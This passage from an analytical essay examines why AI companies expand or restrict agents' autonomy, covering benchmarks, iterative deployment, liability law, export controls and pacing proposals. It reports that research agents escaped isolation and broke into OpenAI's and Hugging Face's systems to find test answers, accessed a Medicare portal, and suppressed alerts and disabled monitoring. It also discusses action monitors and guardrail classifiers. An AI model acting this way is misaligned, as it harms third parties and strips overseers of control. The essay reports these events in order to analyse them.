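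The 2026 scores in the table come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) and are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones because the tests were run differently. The scores also measure only whether the final result is right. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 intermediate goals and used AI judges to check each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 percent on this measure, compared with 83.4 percent on OSWorld. On the longer office tasks of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent even with credit for partly completed work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

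A model can also be good at using a computer before it is safe to let it use one unsupervised. OpenAI tested its models on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in ChatGPT Work, failed 22.0 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra failed 2.4 percent of the time. Automatic review of the model's actions reduced these rates to 4.3 and 1.8 percent. A company can build such a check without waiting for a better model, so an agent may be ready for wider use before its underlying model is.

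### The safety case for releasing early

Anthropic defended its early launch of computer use as a way to start dealing with safety problems "before the stakes are too high". OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment", which means releasing a product to a small group, studying how people use it, improving the safeguards and then letting more people in. OpenAI gave this as its reason for releasing both plugins and Operator gradually.

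Suppose a company has to see 20 serious mistakes before it knows how to prevent more. If each mistake costs $1,000 with a weak model and $100,000 with a strong one, learning early costs $20,000 instead of $2 million. The saving shrinks if stronger models fail in new ways, because the company will then have to pay for many of the lessons again.

The argument also assumes that customers reveal problems that testers can't. The evidence from OpenAI's Operator is mixed. Before the public could use the product, testers found the attacks that led OpenAI to rapidly improve Operator's monitor. But OpenAI had told its outside testers to avoid causing real harm, so they sometimes used mock websites and emails, and it acknowledged that they may have missed the worst risks. A small public release could reveal some of those risks.

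The safety case for early release also rests on the prediction that launch limits won't last and someone will eventually add the power. If a company could keep a dangerous model away from computers altogether, it wouldn't need to practise on a weak one.

A company in a hurry could give the same reasons, because almost any launch can be described as a way to learn. How it handles the release is more informative. A company that releases early for safety should say beforehand what results would make it widen access or withdraw the feature. It should admit only as many people as it needs to learn from, publish the failures it finds, and wait when the results are bad, even if a rival is gaining customers. A company in a hurry would tend to widen access on a commercial schedule, whatever the results.

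By these standards, the record is mixed. OpenAI first offered Operator only to its Pro subscribers in the United States, and it published the rates at which attacks succeeded. According to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks*, the company promised not to widen access until it was confident of the agent's "safety and usability at scale". OpenAI set no numerical threshold for this, so outsiders can't tell whether it met the condition. Six months later it released ChatGPT agent to Plus and Team subscribers as well as Pro, while acknowledging that the overall risk was higher than with Operator. Anthropic offered its first version of computer use to developers as a public beta, but started Claude for Chrome with only 1,000 subscribers, which looks much more like an experiment.

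### Where the four explanations disagree

OpenAI let Codex use the internet 18 days after launch and announced no new model with the change, so better technology is an unlikely reason. Demand is a better explanation because programmers constantly need to download software and consult documentation, although 18 days is a short time to learn from customers. OpenAI may also have planned the change before launch.

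The readiness of safeguards explains the timing of two additions better than the ability of the model. OpenAI launched the browser in ChatGPT Work with a rule against signing in to websites, although the best models were by then scoring above people on OSWorld and ChatGPT agent, with a weaker model, had been free to use sites that require signing in. OpenAI dropped the rule once it had added protections for passwords. Similarly, Claude Code's auto mode arrived with a new classifier and ran on a model that customers already had.

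None of these cases shows a company losing customers because it was more careful than a rival, and Claude Code's growth is evidence against the third premise. Customers were already spending billions of dollars on it when manual approval was the default. However, they could turn off the approval prompts, and many did. A company may lose little business by setting a cautious default that customers can change, but Claude Code's growth is weaker evidence about limits they can't remove.

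## What slows or reverses the granting of autonomy

OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's browser on 3 July 2023, about seven weeks after opening it to all Plus subscribers. Users had found that it could show the full text of paywalled articles. OpenAI said it wanted to "do right by content owners" and promised that browsing would return soon, Digital Trends reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI disables ChatGPT browsing with clumsy justification* points out that many other tools get around paywalls. OpenAI brought browsing back on 27 September and gave websites a way to keep ChatGPT out.

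A short withdrawal like this fits the fourth premise, that developers seldom restore a limit once they have lifted it.

### Limits that came back and limits that stayed

| Restored limit | Who acted | Reason | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No browsing in ChatGPT, July 2023 | OpenAI | Users could read paywalled articles | 12 weeks |
| No outside agent tools on Claude subscriptions, April 2026 | Anthropic | Scarce computing capacity | About six weeks, then allowed up to a monthly credit |
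| No access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | National security | 19 days |
| No code or internet tools in some OpenAI research, July 2026 | OpenAI | Its agents broke into another company | Code returned "fairly quickly" in a limited form, but some work was still paused after four weeks |
| Manual approval in some unattended Claude Code sessions, October 2026 | Anthropic | None given | At least three weeks |

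Only the first and last of these reduced what a released system could do by itself. Anthropic's April change affected what customers paid, the Commerce Department's order removed whole models, and OpenAI's July restrictions applied to its own research. Companies also retire products, but when OpenAI closed plugins in 2024 and began retiring Atlas in 2026, it already had replacements with similar or greater powers.

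Some launch limits have lasted much longer. OpenAI required a person to confirm purchases when it launched Operator in January 2025, and it still did when it introduced ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026. OpenAI never lifted this limit, so these cases don't test the fourth premise, but they do count against the conclusion that limits at release don't help predict later powers. A prediction in early 2025 that ChatGPT would keep asking before it spent money would have held for at least 22 months, while a similar prediction about Codex's internet access would have failed after 18 days. The break-even rule suggests why the purchase limit lasted, since the loss from a wrong payment can far outweigh the few seconds a customer spends checking it.

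### The US government's order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented for the government to apply export controls to AI models and access to them. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly establish each customer's nationality.

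The government didn't publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Other agencies didn't review it first either. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no such review was necessary. A single department could therefore take a company's best models off the market by sending a letter.

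US officials were concerned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The department lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added more safeguards by then, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

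The order shows that a government can override commercial pressure almost immediately. But it controlled who could use the models, not which tools they could call or when they had to ask for approval. The government similarly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according to DW. Customers who lost Fable 5 could presumably keep running agents on older Claude models with the same tools.

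### What OpenAI cut back after its agents' break-ins

An accident gives a company a good reason to restore a limit, and OpenAI disclosed several serious ones in 2026.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Agents that were supposed to be isolated reached the internet, then broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a model that the company had never planned to release, running with fewer safeguards than its products have. According to KQED, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

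OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company cut back its research agents' tools. OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a more limited way to run code and reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

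Some of the new restrictions are expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. When the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI's customers kept their tools after the break-in and soon received more. The company says the incident didn't affect how its products worked. On 25 August, five weeks after admitting its part in the break-in, OpenAI dropped the rule that kept ChatGPT Work from signing in to websites. The next day it published its account of the incident, which it called a "warning shot".

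OpenAI also delayed its next major model only briefly. On 10 August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company had paused parts of its work on Astra, perhaps the first time a leading AI company had publicly slowed a model because of cybersecurity concerns. By early September, OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026).

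OpenAI has an argument for treating its products differently. In a test it designed after the break-in, its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The monitoring result is weaker evidence because the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. The test suggests that the safeguards matter a great deal, but it covered hacking tasks and provides little evidence about agents that shop or handle email.

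Two other incidents came to light later. In one, on 18 June, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It reached both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new internal measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

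That month OpenAI also disclosed that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI doesn't appear to have restricted its customers' agents further after either disclosure, and in November it gave some customers' assistants a way to pay for things.

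All of this is consistent with the fourth premise but doesn't fully test it, because OpenAI's research agents had caused the damage. OpenAI might have withdrawn ChatGPT Work for much longer if that product had emptied customers' bank accounts.

### How liability changes the break-even point

In the earlier travel example, the AI system got 2 percent of changes wrong, and a $0.50 check caught half of those errors. The company still did better without the check because outsiders bore $60 of each $100 loss.

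Suppose the law now lets those outsiders sue. They recover only a share q of their losses, because some never learn who caused the problem and others don't think a lawsuit is worth the trouble. The company then loses $40 + $60q per uncaught error, and the check pays when

0.02 × 0.5 × (40 + 60q) > 0.50,

or when q is greater than one sixth. Even fairly weak liability would therefore preserve this check. It wouldn't preserve every check: at an error rate of 0.5 percent, the company would drop this one even if it paid for all the damage.

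How much autonomy an agent gets also depends on who is liable for its mistakes. A travel company that is liable for a wrong booking can keep its reviewer or buy a more cautious agent. If the AI provider is liable, it has a reason to build approval prompts that customers can't turn off.

Courts have generally treated AI systems as tools and held the people or companies using them responsible. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, a passenger who was refused a bereavement fare because he had relied on advice from the airline's chatbot. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had only given advice, so a company can be liable even for a system that can't take actions itself.

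Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software make a binding contract that no person has reviewed. A customer who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's software can often cancel if the software gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake and she acts promptly. This gives sellers a reason to keep a confirmation step.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects caused by later updates under their control. A provider that adds a dangerous capability after release therefore can't defend itself by showing that the original product was safe. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses such as the price of a wrongly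 booked flight.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. He claims that the company misled the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from practices he considers risky.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also argues that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' experiments, the same problem as the hotel's empty room in the travel example. OpenAI's spokesperson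 told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

If Bonta wins, OpenAI will have to spend more on containing its research agents. The effect on products would be less direct. According to the complaint, OpenAI puts safeguards in its released models but leaves them out during experiments, so the company could comply without adding any approval prompts to ChatGPT.

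Alabama also opened an investigation into OpenAI in August, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). At least eight states had already sued the company over harm they attribute to its chatbot. OpenAI is preparing to go public, and investors may care about the cost of these cases well before a court decides any of them.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

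Websites can also limit what agents do. Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity because the assistant in its Comet browser shopped in customers' Amazon accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. On 9 March 2026, a federal court in California ordered Perplexity to stop. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated that order on 4 August.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which returns instructions for using the site. Only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The appeals court therefore concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under federal or California anti-hacking law. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*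 (Rijo, 2026) adds that the court considered the assistant a tool, not a person, under those laws.

The court also wrote that a ban would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling sends the case back to the lower court, where Amazon can still argue that Perplexity broke Amazon's terms of service or committed another civil wrong.

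The decision makes it harder for websites to keep agents out, but it may not protect every agent design. Cooley notes that a company could still be liable if its own servers contacted the website or if it had more control over the agent. ChatGPT Work's browser runs on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI can't count on the reasoning that protected Perplexity. The law may therefore favour agents that run on customers' own computers, although a successful prompt injection there could do more damage than on a provider's isolated machine.

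### Organisations that change slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect institutions to slow AI even where no law forbids it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, developing products that use it, and people adopting those products. They expect adoption to be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to change their rules, training and habits. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them.

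Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition will generally reward companies for giving up control, since a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be good for business. They give the example of self-driving cars, where Uber and Cruise abandoned their programmes after serious accidents while the more careful Waymo expanded.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly, but expect human and organisational change to determine the pace of its effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

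Programmers, who can test an agent's work, adopted agents long before shoppers did. Some websites' security measures still blocked ChatGPT Work after it gained permission to sign in to sites. Anthropic made auto mode the default for large organisations six weeks later than for smaller teams, and customers such as Gusto kept manual approval for their most sensitive systems.

But organisations hardly slowed the switch to auto mode as the default. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory to get the most out of electric motors, whereas Anthropic could make the switch for most individual and team customers less than five months after previewing auto mode. Knowledge workers also began using Codex for reports and contracts, which have no automatic test. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that economic effects will take years to appear, but an agent can have permissions that let it do damage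 long before it changes how a company works.

Limits on an AI system's autonomy are more likely to last when the user has a reason to keep them. A bank that must explain each payment to a regulator has a reason to keep a person involved, even if its AI provider would allow full automation, while a freelance programmer who accepts the default settings has no such reason.

### Scientist AI and who would pay for it

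Another approach is to build AI that is valuable without acting. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and his colleagues proposed such a system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of their "Scientist AI" would produce theories to explain data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would estimate their uncertainty. Developers would train the system to explain the world rather than to imitate or please people, in the hope that it would have no goals of its own. Unlike Drexler's bounded services, which can act within set limits, it would leave all action to others.

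An AI that only explains could be worth almost as much as an agent where human approval isn't the slowest step. If a laboratory needs 30 days to test a hypothesis and a scientist needs an hour to approve the test, removing the approval would save only about 0.1 percent of the time. Scientific research is one of the main uses Bengio and his colleagues propose for their system. Such an AI would be worth much less to a company that changes thousands of bookings a day, because an employee would still have to make every change.

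They also propose using the system as a guardrail that would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause harm, and allow the action only if that probability was low enough. Claude Code's classifier already does this more crudely, and in Anthropic's test it caught 89 percent of dangerous commands. If the travel company had a guardrail that caught the same share of errors, each check would save $1.78, compared with $1.00 for a check by the employee. Companies would pay for that, but many would then do without the employee, so a good guardrail could make agents safer and also lead companies to give them more autonomy.

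Tallinn's old objection also applies here, since a customer could connect a Scientist AI to a "master" program that carries out its answers. The design is meant to prevent an AI from pursuing its own goals, but people could still use the AI to pursue theirs. A provider would still have to restrict the questions or watch for such use.

Donors have paid for most of the work on Scientist AI so far. Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it, with about $30 million from donors including Tallinn. Anthropic spent more than 160 times as much on short-term computing in one quarter of 2026. Governments could fund the research for the public benefit, and companies that are liable for their agents' mistakes might buy Scientist AI as a guardrail. It is harder to see who would pay for it as a replacement for agents when customers can buy a system that does the work for them.

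### Calls for pacing and models held back

By late 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for limits on the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. According to The Next Web (30 November), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

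These proposals mainly concern how quickly companies train stronger models. OpenAI suggests measuring how well a model predicts text, and that score doesn't change when someone connects the model to a bank account. A company could stay within the limit and still remove every approval prompt from its products. Amodei's risk assessments could cover tools and permissions, but only if the law required companies to repeat them whenever they gave a released model new powers.

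The calls do show that executives feel the pressure the third premise describes. A company that expected to lose nothing by slowing down would have less need for rules that also bind its rivals. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* suggests that slower development could hurt OpenAI commercially, though it quotes Altman saying that safety matters more than "any company's momentum". OpenAI's July pause did no obvious damage to its sales of agents. Codex and ChatGPT Work reached 20 million weekly users in late August, while some of OpenAI's research was still on hold. But those products ran on models that OpenAI had already trained, so the commercial cost of a longer pause might not have appeared until much later.

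Both companies also have unreleased models. Axios reported on 24 November that these were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. If the companies keep holding these models back, that will be a more important limit on commercial pressure than any approval prompt, because customers need access to a model before they can give it tools.

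A model that customers can't use may still have plenty of tools and autonomy inside the company. Fortune reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and entered the Medicare portal were running on research models, and those that disabled monitoring were working inside OpenAI. Keeping a model internal removes customer pressure, but the company still has reason to let the model act, because faster research helps the company compete.
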